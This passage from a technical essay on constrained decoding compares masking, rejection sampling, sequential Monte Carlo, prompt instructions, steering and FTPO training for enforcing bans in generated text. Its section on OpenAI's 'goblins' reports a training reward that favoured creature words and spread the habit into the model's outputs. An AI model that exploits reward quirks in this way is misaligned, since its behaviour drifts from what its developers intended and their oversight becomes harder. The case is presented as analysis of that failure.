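If one further step completes the shop's reply, masking multiplies the probability of an acceptable "You should have" reply by 1/0.01 = 100 and an acceptable "We're sorry" reply by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Correct conditioning multiplies both by 1/0.099, or about 10. Filtering here must cause a divergence from the unfiltered model of at least −log 0.099, or 2.31, but masking causes a divergence of 4.16. The excess arises because masking multiplies the two replies by different factors. If Z were the same for every reply, masking would give the correct probabilities.

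Correct probabilities do not guarantee a good answer, though. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the answer, in JSON. The masked model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. The correct answer is 14. Every legal answer starts with the same forced brackets and field name, so the low Z values at those tokens cannot favour 27 over 14, and correct conditioning would hardly change the odds. The model did badly because the format left no space for intermediate steps.

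Reddy and colleagues first have the model write a draft without the mask, then put the draft in the prompt and apply the mask to a second version. This raises Z, because the model is more likely to write the answer in the required format when the prompt already contains a worked-out answer. Average accuracy across six models and four sets of reasoning problems rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. The method requires an additional generation for each answer.

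### Rejecting whole texts

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to condition correctly. The unfiltered model writes a complete text, a program checks it, and the model starts again if the text fails. Accepted texts have exactly the same frequencies relative to each other as in the unfiltered model's output. The average number of attempts is one divided by the share of acceptable texts, so the shop in the example above would need about ten per reply. If 84 percent of replies were acceptable, it would need about 1.2.

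The method becomes impractical when the model rarely satisfies the rule. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, had Llama 3.1 8B write test scripts for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 satisfied the required grammar.

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, reduce the waste with a program that records every forbidden token it finds while checking a text, including tokens the model did not choose, and removes their probability from later attempts. In a grammar for sums such as "1+0+1", checking the illegal text "0++" also shows that no sum can begin with "+" or "01". In their example, ruling out all three beginnings removes about 0.6 of the total probability, compared with 0.09 for ruling out only "0++". The accepted texts still have exactly the right frequencies.

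In tests that involved generating inputs for software, a sampler that recorded only observed failures could still reject more than 99 percent of texts after 1,000 attempts. The new method rejected 70 to 95 percent after 100 attempts. It has to learn afresh for each prompt, so it is more useful to a software tester who needs hundreds of inputs from one prompt than to a shop that answers each message once.

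### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling has to finish a text before discarding it. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) writes several drafts in parallel, called particles, and abandons unpromising ones along the way. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use three steps:

1. Extend each draft by one token, with the usual mask.
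2. Multiply the draft's weight by the Z of that step, and by the result of any slower check.
3. If the weights have become very unequal, draw a new set of drafts at random in proportion to weight, so that heavy drafts are likely to appear several times and light ones to disappear. Then make all the weights equal again.

With ten drafts, the shop would typically have nine that open with "You should have" and one that opens with "We're sorry". At the next step, Z is 0.01 for each of the nine and 0.9 for the other. The "We're sorry" draft then has 0.9 of a total weight of 0.99, or 91 percent, which is the correct share.

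SMC can only copy drafts it already has. If each draft has a 90 percent chance of opening with "You should have", the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and then reweighting can't recover the better opening. With fifty drafts, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. For the five-letter rule, Lew and colleagues used SMC to get a fluent continuation that begins "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

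Loula and colleagues tested SMC with ten drafts on four tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B had to express a goal in a formal planning language, its accuracy was 6.3 percent without a filter, 8.6 percent with masking and 41.9 percent with SMC. Most of this gain came from a slower check that simulated the plan. Weighting by Z alone made no significant difference on that task, but it raised accuracy in writing database queries from 55.9 to 59.7 percent. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, in addition to the computation needed to run ten drafts.

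### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

Masking requires checking every token in the vocabulary against the rule. Automata make this fast for some rules, but it can be far too slow when the rule is an arbitrary program. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw tokens until one passes, much as value-filtered decoding does, but they also remove each rejected token so that it can't be drawn again. In most steps, their method needs to check only two or three tokens.

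SMC also needs Z, which the program no longer knows because it hasn't checked every token. It therefore keeps drawing until it finds a second legal token, which may be the same as the first, and estimates Z as

(1 − r)/(n + 1),

where r is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first success and n is the number of rejections overall. Take the shop's ban on "forgot" and "failed", for which the true Z is 0.50. If the program draws "forgot", then "entered", then "may", r is 0.30 and n is 1, so the estimate is 0.35. A single estimate can be well off, but the average over many is exactly Z, which is sufficient for SMC.

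Lipkin and colleagues tested this method, using five drafts, against simpler methods on five tasks. The table gives scores out of 100, with seconds per example in parentheses. The molecule score measures how drug-like the generated molecule is.

| Task | Unfiltered | Step-by-step filter | Ten whole texts, failures discarded | Adaptive sampling with SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 (0.8) | 56.9 (1.1) | 60.0 (2.8) | 60.8 (5.3) |
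| JSON | 68.3 (2.4) | 78.1 (3.8) | 84.5 (6.2) | 90.3 (10.5) |
| Planning goals | 3.2 (1.1) | 18.0 (0.8) | 20.5 (4.6) | 52.8 (2.6) |
| Molecules | 15.0 (0.5) | 56.8 (0.6) | 53.9 (2.0) | 56.8 (1.5) |
| Text patterns | 57.0 (0.1) | 99.3 (0.1) | 78.1 (0.3) | 99.0 (0.4) |

The correction helped most with planning goals and JSON. It added nothing for molecules and text patterns, where the step-by-step check already blocks every prefix that has no legal ending. For database queries, discarding invalid texts at the end worked almost as well as the correction and took about half the time. A full mask was feasible only for text patterns, where it took 6.9 seconds per text, about fifty times as long as the step-by-step filter that checks only the tokens it draws.

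### Markov chain methods

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a complete legal text and revise it. At each step, the program cuts the text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest under the mask, and decides at random whether to keep the new version. The chance of keeping it depends on how probable each version is under the unfiltered model and how readily the masked model produces it. If the program always rewrites from the beginning, this chance is

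min(1, product of the new text's Z values / product of the old text's Z values).

The shop's program would always accept a change from a "You should have" reply to a "We're sorry" reply, since 0.9/0.01 is far above 1. It would accept the opposite change only about 1 percent of the time. The share of "You should have" replies therefore falls from 90 percent toward the correct 9 percent, but slowly, because the masked model proposes "We're sorry" only one time in ten. After ten rewrites, the share would still be about 34 percent. The rewrites must also run one after another, whereas SMC can run its drafts in parallel.

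The main practical test was fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. The inputs need to be both legal and varied. One hour of fuzzing that started from 100 masked outputs exercised 28.3 percent of SQLite's code branches. Starting from texts revised ten times raised this to 33.7 percent. The version of the method with the best coverage matched the correct probabilities less closely than the other versions, although the differences were small. Variety seems to have mattered more for fuzzing than an exact match.

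Both SMC and Markov chain methods approach the correct probabilities as the number of drafts or rewrites grows. Parys and colleagues object that neither gives the user a principled way to tell when that number is large enough.

### Planning for the whole constraint

Fewer drafts are needed if the initial choices take the whole rule into account. One of the two ways Dang and colleagues do this is with a stricter mask, which removes any token from which the text can't reach a legal ending within the remaining token budget. To build the mask, the program works backward from the automaton's final states and marks which states can still reach one in time. In their function-calling test, where a model writes a structured request to another program, every output generated with this mask followed the format, and generation took 1.10 times as long per token as it did without filtering.

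The stricter mask wouldn't help the shop choose between its two openings, because each has at least one acceptable ending. The other method also estimates how probable a legal ending is, using a hidden Markov model as TRACE does for toxicity. It takes 3 to 10 times as long as unfiltered generation, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. On database queries, accuracy with four drafts was 65.4 percent with ordinary masking, 66.8 percent with the stricter mask and 67.9 percent with the probability estimates. With a single draft, the estimates lowered accuracy from 59.8 to 56.2 percent.

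Özgü and colleagues get a similar correction with less computation by training a small classifier on 1,000 unfiltered outputs per grammar, each labelled as legal or illegal. The classifier takes as input the grammar checker's internal state, which the filter already computes. On 12 of 14 grammars for logical formulas, its simpler version came closer to the correct probabilities than masking did. Generating a text took 2.5 seconds with this version, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for a sampler that adjusts to its failed attempts as it runs.

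### From code to tone

Most of these tests involve code, data formats or required keywords, where a program can determine whether a text follows the rules. They do not measure how much step-by-step filtering distorts tone, or how many drafts it would take to correct the distortion. Loula and colleagues suggest that the distortion may be less severe in their formal tasks than in natural language. If so, correcting it could help ordinary prose more.

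McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested ordinary dialogue. Their models had to use a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", in conversation with a learner of English. With SMC, the success rate of a model with half a billion parameters rose from 58 percent with one draft to 98 percent with eight. Limiting the vocabulary to about 3,400 word forms lowered success with four drafts from 95 to 85 percent, but eight drafts brought it back to 94. Speed stayed above 100 words per minute with up to 32 drafts, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell to 60. These results are encouraging for English prose, but a short program can detect a grammatical construction like "enjoy swimming" far more reliably than it can detect whether a sentence blames someone.

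The closest this research comes to tone is toxicity. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) uses a whole-sentence correction to enforce a list of banned expressions. The method takes a sentence from the model, considers similarly worded sentences without those expressions, and chooses among them with weights based on the model's probabilities. For example, "He's full of" followed by a swear word becomes "He's full time employed". The method reduced toxicity more than comparable approaches did, but it still enforced only a word list.

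*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) comes closer, because it uses classifiers to define its targets. Its tests used models that are very small by current standards to generate toxic stories and product reviews of varying sentiment. The story test aimed to produce toxic text rather than prevent it, as a way of finding rare bad behaviour.

Z may be a poor early sign of problems with tone. After "The payment failed because you", a mask that blocks only explicit accusations may block almost nothing, so Z stays near 1 and every draft keeps about the same weight. To favour the better drafts, SMC would then need an estimate of how each is likely to end, like the value estimates that FUDGE and similar filters use.

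Rejecting whole replies avoids that problem, but the results depend on the classifier that judges them. Suppose 22 percent of the model's replies are acceptable and the other 78 percent blame the customer. If the classifier passes every acceptable reply and 5 percent of the rest, the replies that pass will include 3.9 percent of all replies that blame the customer, alongside the 22 percent that are acceptable. About 15 percent of the replies the shop sends would therefore still blame the customer, however many drafts it generated.

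## The same prohibition as an instruction, a filter, an internal adjustment or further training

A token-level filter is worth running only if the shop can't get the same result by adding a sentence to the prompt. An instruction such as "Don't blame the customer" takes a minute to write, works on hosted models whose logits the shop can't access, and states the norm directly, whereas a filter needs a list of words or a classifier. The case for a filter therefore depends on how often instructions fail and whether they make replies worse. Recent experiments have found both problems, though they measured the damage to replies mostly in small models.

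### How reliably models follow a ban

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve instructions at a time and used a program to check whether they followed each one. The models included several weaker ones as well as GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer their developers' newest.

A ban on one word was among the easiest instructions to follow. Averaged over all 15 models, texts avoided the word 98 percent of the time when there was no other instruction, and 87 percent when there were at least seven others. Avoiding a letter was much harder, with a success rate of 47 percent even when it was the only instruction. Of GPT-5.5's 58 failures on this rule, 50 were refusals that explained why the task was infeasible and contained the letter. A static mask enforces a letter ban perfectly,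 so this is about the clearest case for using a filter instead of an instruction.

Models did far worse at following all the instructions at once. GPT-5.5, the best of them, fell below 50 percent at seven instructions, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Vasileva found that failures on different instructions are nearly independent, so the success rates roughly multiply. A model that follows each of eight instructions 90 percent of the time gets all eight right about 43 percent of the time. If a filter enforced three of them perfectly without disturbing the rest, that figure would rise to 59 percent. Vasileva mentions this use of constrained decoding but did not test it.

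Allowing five attempts per prompt raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 percentage points. Independent attempts would have added 51 to 54, but the models tended to fail the same prompts each time. If a shop rejects whole replies and starts over, its failures may therefore be concentrated in a few messages that need many attempts.

Vasileva used only rules that a program can check, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would follow a rule about tone, such as "don't blame the customer".

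### When the forbidden word is the obvious one

An average of 98 percent is also weak evidence about a word that the answer calls for. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested such words on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The 2,500 prompts covered idioms, facts, common sense, everyday descriptions and surreal scenes, and each had one natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the expected word with no ban. Rana then added an instruction not to use that word and had the model answer each prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 answers.

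| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers containing it despite the ban |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 43.9% |

If P is the word's probability without the ban, the curve that best fits these results is

violation rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 P)),

which runs from 5 percent at P = 0 to 45 percent at P = 1. It predicts averages well but single prompts badly.

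An instruction not to use a word varies in strength from prompt to prompt, unlike a logit bias of fixed size. Rana divided prompts into failures, where the model's greedy answer under the ban contained the word, and successes, where it did not. Among prompts where the word's probability was at least 0.8 before the ban, the ban lowered it by an average of 0.90 in the 465 successes but only 0.19 in the 438 failures. Rana points out that part of this gap follows from the definition, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word stays likely. Still, the two groups looked nearly identical before the ban.

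Telling a model not to use a word can also make the word more likely. The ban raised the word's probability in 27 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes, or about 410 of the 2,500 prompts. In well over half of those 410, the greedy answer still avoided the word. The effect did the most damage where the word had been unlikely before the ban. Of the 1,004 prompts where its probability started below 0.2, only 62 failed, but in those 62 the ban raised the probability by 0.41 on average. Banning words that the model hardly ever writes may therefore do some harm. When the word was already likely, failures usually occurred because the ban had too little effect.

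Rana traced the difference to the last six of the model's 28 layers. In failures on high-probability words, the final layer's feed-forward network, which transforms the internal values at each position, added 12.4 to the word's logit, compared with 9.7 in successes. That layer's attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier text, subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

To test cause and effect, Rana replaced late-layer values with those from the same prompt without the ban. In successes, this undid the suppression and raised the word's probability by up to 0.38. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban itself had been promoting the word. Greater attention to the named word than to "Do not" did not explain the failures, because it occurred in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes. Rana had not checked how common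 this pattern was in successes for the paper's first version, and reran every experiment after finding this and several other errors.

These results all come from one seven-billion-parameter model giving one-word answers. Larger models may suppress words better, and a longer reply gives the model more room to rephrase but also more chances to use the banned word. Rana suggests naming a category instead of the word, such as "Do not mention any cities", but has not tested whether that works. A mask doesn't prime the model, because the model never reads the list of banned words, but it can't supply a good alternative either. If "Paris" is the only correct answer and the mask blocks it, the model has to say something else, which may be a wrong answer such as "Lyon".

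### The cost of an instruction that works

A model may also follow the rule but write a worse answer, which compliance rates don't measure. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven models 40 questions that called for detailed explanations or advice. They then repeated the questions with a trivial ban added, for example on commas, bullet points or the word "the". For most bans, the models complied more than 90 percent of the time. But when GPT-4o compared the answers side by side, it rated the restricted ones 17 to 48 percent less comprehensive, depending on the model.

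The restricted answers lost information as well as padding. In a sample of 192 pairs of answers, they kept only about half of the factual claims in the originals. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which answer was which, also rated the restricted answers as less informative, but marked them down much less for readability and wordiness.

The models could write fuller answers under the same bans. For the bans on commas and on "the", Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also had each model answer freely and then rewrite its answer to comply. The table gives the average answer length as a share of the unrestricted answer's length.

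| Model | Ban in the prompt | Free answer, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

A simple probe could predict much of the variation in answer length from the model's internal state before it wrote anything. The ban seems to have switched the models to a different kind of answer from the start. Three of the models had versions without instruction training, and these showed only small, inconsistent effects, so the problem probably comes from that training.

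More realistic rules had similar effects. Asking for a professional tone, which is fairly close to what the shop wants, made Llama's answers 13 percent less comprehensive and Qwen's 20 percent less. Asking Qwen to leave out openers such as "Certainly!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113. The shop might welcome shorter replies as long as they still include the step that would fix the payment.

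A shop testing a new instruction could also easily miss the loss. When a judge rated Llama's answers one at a time, the average drop in quality was 3.5 percent, but comparing them with the unrestricted answers showed a 23 percent drop in comprehensiveness. The shop should therefore read the new replies next to the old ones.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did not test whether a filter avoids this loss. A filter leaves the prompt unchanged, so the model at least begins the answer it would normally give. They cite research on structured formats that found most of the loss in quality came from the instruction and little from masking. But masks can also damage text, as the long ban lists did in the *Antislop* tests. The seven models Baghaei Potraghloo's group tested were small or fairly old by late 2026. Larger models did not always lose less, since Llama 3.3 70B lost more than Llama 3.1 8B,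 but the newest models may behave differently.

### Taboo with four kinds of ban

The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues compares instructions, filters and internal steering on the same task. For each of 194 Italian cards, a model had to describe the target word in at most 30 words. Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b wrote the descriptions, and gpt-oss-20b did so both with and without reasoning.

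One condition listed the forbidden words in the prompt and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root. Two others used the filters described earlier, the stem ban and backtracking. The fourth, tested only with Gemma, changed the model's internal numerical values using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks those values down into many "features". These features often correspond to recognisable concepts, and only a few are active at once.

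For each forbidden word, the program ran the model on the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and picked the feature that responded most strongly. During generation it then changed the internal values h at layer 29 of 34 to

h′ = h + α‖h‖d,

where d is the average direction of the chosen features, ‖h‖ is the size of h, and α sets the strength so that the change points away from the forbidden concepts. The prompt in this condition did not mention the forbidden words.

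The table shows the percentage of descriptions that broke no rule. The figures in parentheses are the percentage that gave away the target word, which also loses the game.

| Model | No ban | Instruction | Stem ban | Backtracking | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 (1.5) | 91.2 (1.5) | 98.5 (1.5) | 96.4 (3.6) | 55.7 (1.0) |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7 (12.9) | 72.2 (3.1) | 82.5 (17.5) | 82.0 (17.5) | not tested |
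| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.0 (4.1) | 97.4 (2.1) | 92.3 (7.7) | 87.1 (12.4) | not tested |

The filters did better than the instruction for Gemma and for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, the instruction did better, at 97.4 percent against 92.3 and 87.1 percent for the filters. The stem ban stopped every forbidden word, and backtracking missed at most 1.5 percent. Nearly all of the filters' failures were descriptions that contained the target word, which was on neither filter's list.

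The filters seem to have caused some of these leaks. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave away the target in 4.1 percent of descriptions with no ban, and in 7.7 and 12.4 percent with the filters. Removing the obvious clue words probably shifts their probability to other words that fit the sentence, and the target often fits very well. The instruction reduced leaks, although it didn't forbid the target either. A list of forbidden words may resemble the game closely enough that the model follows its unwritten rule against using the target. Adding the target to the ban list would probably put the filters ahead again, but the shop can't list every word that would be a mistake.

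Reasoning made the instruction much more effective, since it worked only 72.2 percent of the time without reasoning. Reasoning also took more computation. The model could use up to 2,048 tokens to produce a 30-word description, and in 1 percent of cases it ran out before finishing.

Steering was the least reliable method. Gemma still used the exact form of a forbidden word in 31.4 percent of descriptions. The feature that responds most to a word is not necessarily the one that makes the model write it, and averaging several features may weaken the effect further.

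### Whether anyone can guess the word

A description must let someone guess the word as well as follow the rules. To test this, Candussio and colleagues first used the two models as guessers and checked whether the target's first token was among the guesser's ten most probable tokens. With Gemma both describing and guessing, this happened for 11.3 percent of cards with the instruction, 17.5 percent with the stem ban, 17.0 percent with backtracking and 21.1 percent with steering, compared with 24.7 percent with no ban.

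The steered descriptions often contained the forbidden words, which Taboo cards ban because they're the best clues, so steering's good score should be discounted somewhat. Leaks similarly inflate the filters' scores for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning. The comparison between the instruction and the stem ban for Gemma is cleaner, because they leaked the target equally often and the stem ban let no forbidden words through.

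Human guessers produced a similar ranking. They found the word for 24 of 63 filtered descriptions (38.1 percent), 9 of 29 steered ones (31.0 percent) and 15 of 64 written under the instruction (23.4 percent). The filters led the instruction by only nine correct guesses, which could be chance. The gap between models and people is much larger. When people wrote descriptions for each other, the guessers found 85 percent of the words from carefully written descriptions and 95 percent from spontaneous ones.

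Candussio and colleagues suggest that instructed models become overly cautious and write descriptions with little information, while a filter pushes the model toward a less obvious but more precise paraphrase. The claim about instructed models fits what Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found, but some of the filtered descriptions were not precise at all. For *semolino* (semolina), the filtered model described a small, salty drop of liquid, like a tear, and the steered model described a pimple.

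Filters and steering also sometimes made the models switch to other languages, as word bans did with GPT-4o mini. About 6 percent of the filtered descriptions and 45 percent of the steered ones switched out of Italian, while those written under an instruction stayed in Italian. For the shop, an occasional sentence in Spanish could be worse than the banned word.

### Training the ban into the model

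The backtracking sampler in *Antislop* is too slow for a busy service with a long ban list, but its corrections can serve as training data. Each time the sampler goes back to the start of a banned phrase, the program records the text up to that point, the token that began the phrase, and the other plausible tokens at that position. *Antislop* uses these records in Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which trains the model to prefer the alternatives without the sampler.

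For the shop, one record might consist of the text "The payment failed because", the rejected token "you" and the chosen tokens "our" and "the". Let Δ be the logit of a chosen token minus that of the rejected one. The first part of the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, is a weighted average over the chosen tokens of

log(1 + exp(m − Δ)), with weight (m − Δ)/m limited to between 0 and 1.

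The margin m is 2 by default. With the earlier probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, Δ starts at about −1.25 for "our" and −1.95 for "the", so both have the full weight of 1. A token's weight falls to 0.5 when its Δ reaches 1 and to zero when Δ reaches 2. At that point the token is about 7.4 times as likely as "you", and training stops favouring it further. If both alternatives reached that point and there were no other candidates, "you" would have a probability of about 0.06.

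The other two parts limit side effects:

- For the chosen and rejected tokens, the loss adds the square of any change in the logit beyond a small free range.
- For every other token in the vocabulary, it adds the square of any change at all.

These penalties apply to logits because changing one token's probability changes all the others through the softmax, so a penalty on probabilities would push on unrelated tokens to compensate. The safeguards were necessary to maintain writing quality. Raising the cut-off so far that it hardly ever applied lowered the writing-quality score from 68 to 20, and the output degenerated into repetitions of a single word. Removing the penalty on the chosen and rejected tokens lowered the score to 40.

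The main comparison was with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the original model as a reference. Here it learned from the same records but could use only one chosen token at a time. The results for gemma-3-12b were:

| Training | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary diversity |
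|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Language models assigned both quality scores. FTPO clearly did less damage than DPO, but with 2,000 patterns, the score for long stories still fell by almost four points, and accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 59.0 to 55.9 percent. Neither loss appeared with 8,000 patterns. In a test with 1,000 patterns, a more cautious setting for DPO nearly eliminated the damage to long stories but reduced banned patterns by only 75 percent, compared with 94 percent for FTPO. Llama 3.3 70B was harder to train. It started repeating itself unless the training changed only its output layer, which reduced banned patterns by 66 percent.

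FTPO has since been applied outside style. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, by Sam Paech, who also led the *Antislop* work, uses it on reasoning models that repeat a passage until they run out of space. The rate of these loops fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent in an early version of one of the company's models, and from 22.9 to 1 percent in Qwen3.5-4B. The token that most often began a loop was " the", followed by " So" and "Alternatively". A static ban list could not include " the", but training can make it less likely at the positions where it starts a loop.

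Training too long tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Even after a successful round, other tokens could start loops, so Liquid AI sometimes runs a second round. Substitutes for a banned expression appear after training much as they do after masking.

A trained model runs at normal speed and needs no access to logits once training is over. But training gives a weaker guarantee than the sampler, which removed every banned pattern, while FTPO left 8 to 17 percent of them. The shop also couldn't respond to a bad complaint by editing the list that afternoon. It would have to collect new records and train again, which took Liquid AI two to three hours for a small model.

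### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that began in training. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, mostly in whimsical metaphors. The increase did not look alarming at first. Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced them to an optional personality called Nerdy, whose prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

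The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had trained the model to adopt the personality with a reward, a score for each output that training tries to raise. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward was higher for outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other outputs for the same task. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with that prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's outputs then became training examples for later models, which could strengthen the habit. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5.

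OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

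OpenAI gives no figures for how well the instruction worked. The words "troll" and "pigeon" are unlikely to come up in most coding sessions, and in Rana's tests, prohibiting an unlikely word by name sometimes backfired. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B, so this may not have been a problem.

A ban on every token that can begin "goblin" or "gremlin" would have removed both words from ChatGPT's replies within a day, without any retraining. It would also have blocked them for a programmer whose game contains goblins, and it would have blocked some harmless words that begin the same way, as Latitude's bans did. A soft ban with backtracking would have done better, because it can allow "goblin" when the user asks about goblins, as it did with "tapestry". It would still have failed where the habit had become so strong that "goblin" was by far the most likely word in a metaphor too.

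Neither kind of ban would have covered the other creatures unless someone had listed them. OpenAI's later search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. After writing "a mischievous little", a model still has to produce a noun, and with "goblin" and "gremlin" banned, "raccoon" is a natural choice. A word list is a poor description of the habit, which was putting creatures into metaphors.

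A filter on replies would not have changed the reward either. Applied during training, it might have kept "goblin" and "gremlin" out of the examples for later models, but the reward could still have favoured mentions of other creatures. It would also have made the cause harder to find, because OpenAI identified the faulty reward by comparing outputs that contained either word with outputs that contained neither.

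## Turning a norm into a rule a decoder can apply

OpenAI's list of creatures described the model's habit poorly, and most norms are at least as hard to describe. Before a decoder can enforce a norm, someone has to encode it as a rule that a program can apply to text. The encoding largely determines which mistakes the filter makes.

### One norm in five encodings

Suppose the shop's norm states that a reply may say what went wrong and what to do next but may not hold the customer responsible, openly or by implication. The table shows five ways to encode this norm, with an invented example of each kind of mistake.

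| Encoding | The shop's version | Acceptable sentence it blocks | Blaming sentence it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Ban "forgot", "failed" and "fault" | "This is our fault." | "You skipped the security code." |
| Pattern | Ban "you" directly followed by "forgot", "failed" or "skipped" | "If you forgot your password, we can reset it." | "Your carelessness stopped the payment." |
| Classifier | Train it on replies that staff have labelled as blaming or not | "You are not to blame for this." | "Most customers get their card number right the first time." |
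| Written principle | Tell the model "Do not blame the customer" | "Your card expired in March, so please add a new one." | "It's nobody's fault, but do read the form next time." |
| Contrasting pair | Train an expert on replies that customers liked and an anti-expert on replies that drew complaints | "We can't refund this payment." | "Thanks for your patience! These things happen when people type in a hurry." |

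The mistakes in the first two rows follow directly from the rules. The others are only likely, because they depend on what a model has learned. A classifier may have learned that the word "blame" mostly occurs in blaming replies. The contrasting pair may have learned that customers dislike bad news, since they complain about refused refunds even when the shop is polite. The pair only reweights tokens, so for it "blocks" means "makes much less likely".

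Lists and patterns are easier to repair than a classifier, which has to be retrained. An employee who notices that the filter blocks "This is our fault" can delete "fault" from the list and know exactly what will change.

### Over-blocking and under-blocking

Research on code generation has precise terms for these mistakes. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those that are valid in the programming language, and those the filter permits. The paper calls a filter incomplete if it rejects some valid programs and unsound if it permits some invalid ones.

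For a norm, let N be the set of texts the norm permits and R the set of texts the rule permits. Over-blocking affects the texts that are in N but not in R, and under-blocking those that are in R but not in N. How much either error matters depends on how often the unfiltered model writes such texts, so the rates are

over-blocking rate = P(the rule blocks a text | the norm permits it),

under-blocking rate = P(the rule permits a text | the norm forbids it).

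Suppose the shop's model writes 1,000 replies, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 blame the customer. The word list blocks 90 of the acceptable replies and 60 of the blaming ones, so its over-blocking rate is 10 percent and its under-blocking rate is 40 percent. Yet 90 of the 150 blocked replies, or 60 percent, are acceptable. When violations are rare, even a filter with a low over-blocking rate can block more acceptable replies than violations.

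Over-blocking can also make the remaining output worse. Biagiola and colleagues tested a filter for TypeScript code that could not handle a function used before its definition. The filter would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 valid programs that a small model wrote without it. In one case, the model would have called a function named isPalindrome and defined it further down. Under the filter, it wrote "is" and then had to complete the name as isNaN, an existing function that tests for something else. The program was valid but gave wrong answers. On one set of programming tasks, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3 percent without the filter and 72.3 percent with it.

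The same researchers also built a filter for TOML, a simple format for configuration files, that permitted all valid TOML. This filter improved results by 2.5 percent for a large model and up to 54 percent for a small one. When they deliberately made it forbid some valid TOML features, performance fell by as much as 97 percent.

This framework applies to norms only by analogy, because nothing settles whether a sentence blames someone the way a compiler settles whether a TypeScript program is valid. Two employees might disagree about "Your card expired in March", so the set N has no sharp boundary. Priorities may also differ. Biagiola and colleagues advise making a filter sound first, even if it then rejects some valid programs, because the guarantee is the point of filtering code. A shop might reasonably accept a few mildly reproachful replies if a stricter filter would keep customers from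 learning that their card has expired.

### What a rule has to see

Some norms take much more information to check than others. The table sorts them by the information a rule needs to determine whether a text complies.

| The rule must see | Example of a norm | Why anything less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Never print a certain slur | A search for the word is enough |
| A whole sentence | Do not blame the customer | "You entered" can begin praise or blame |
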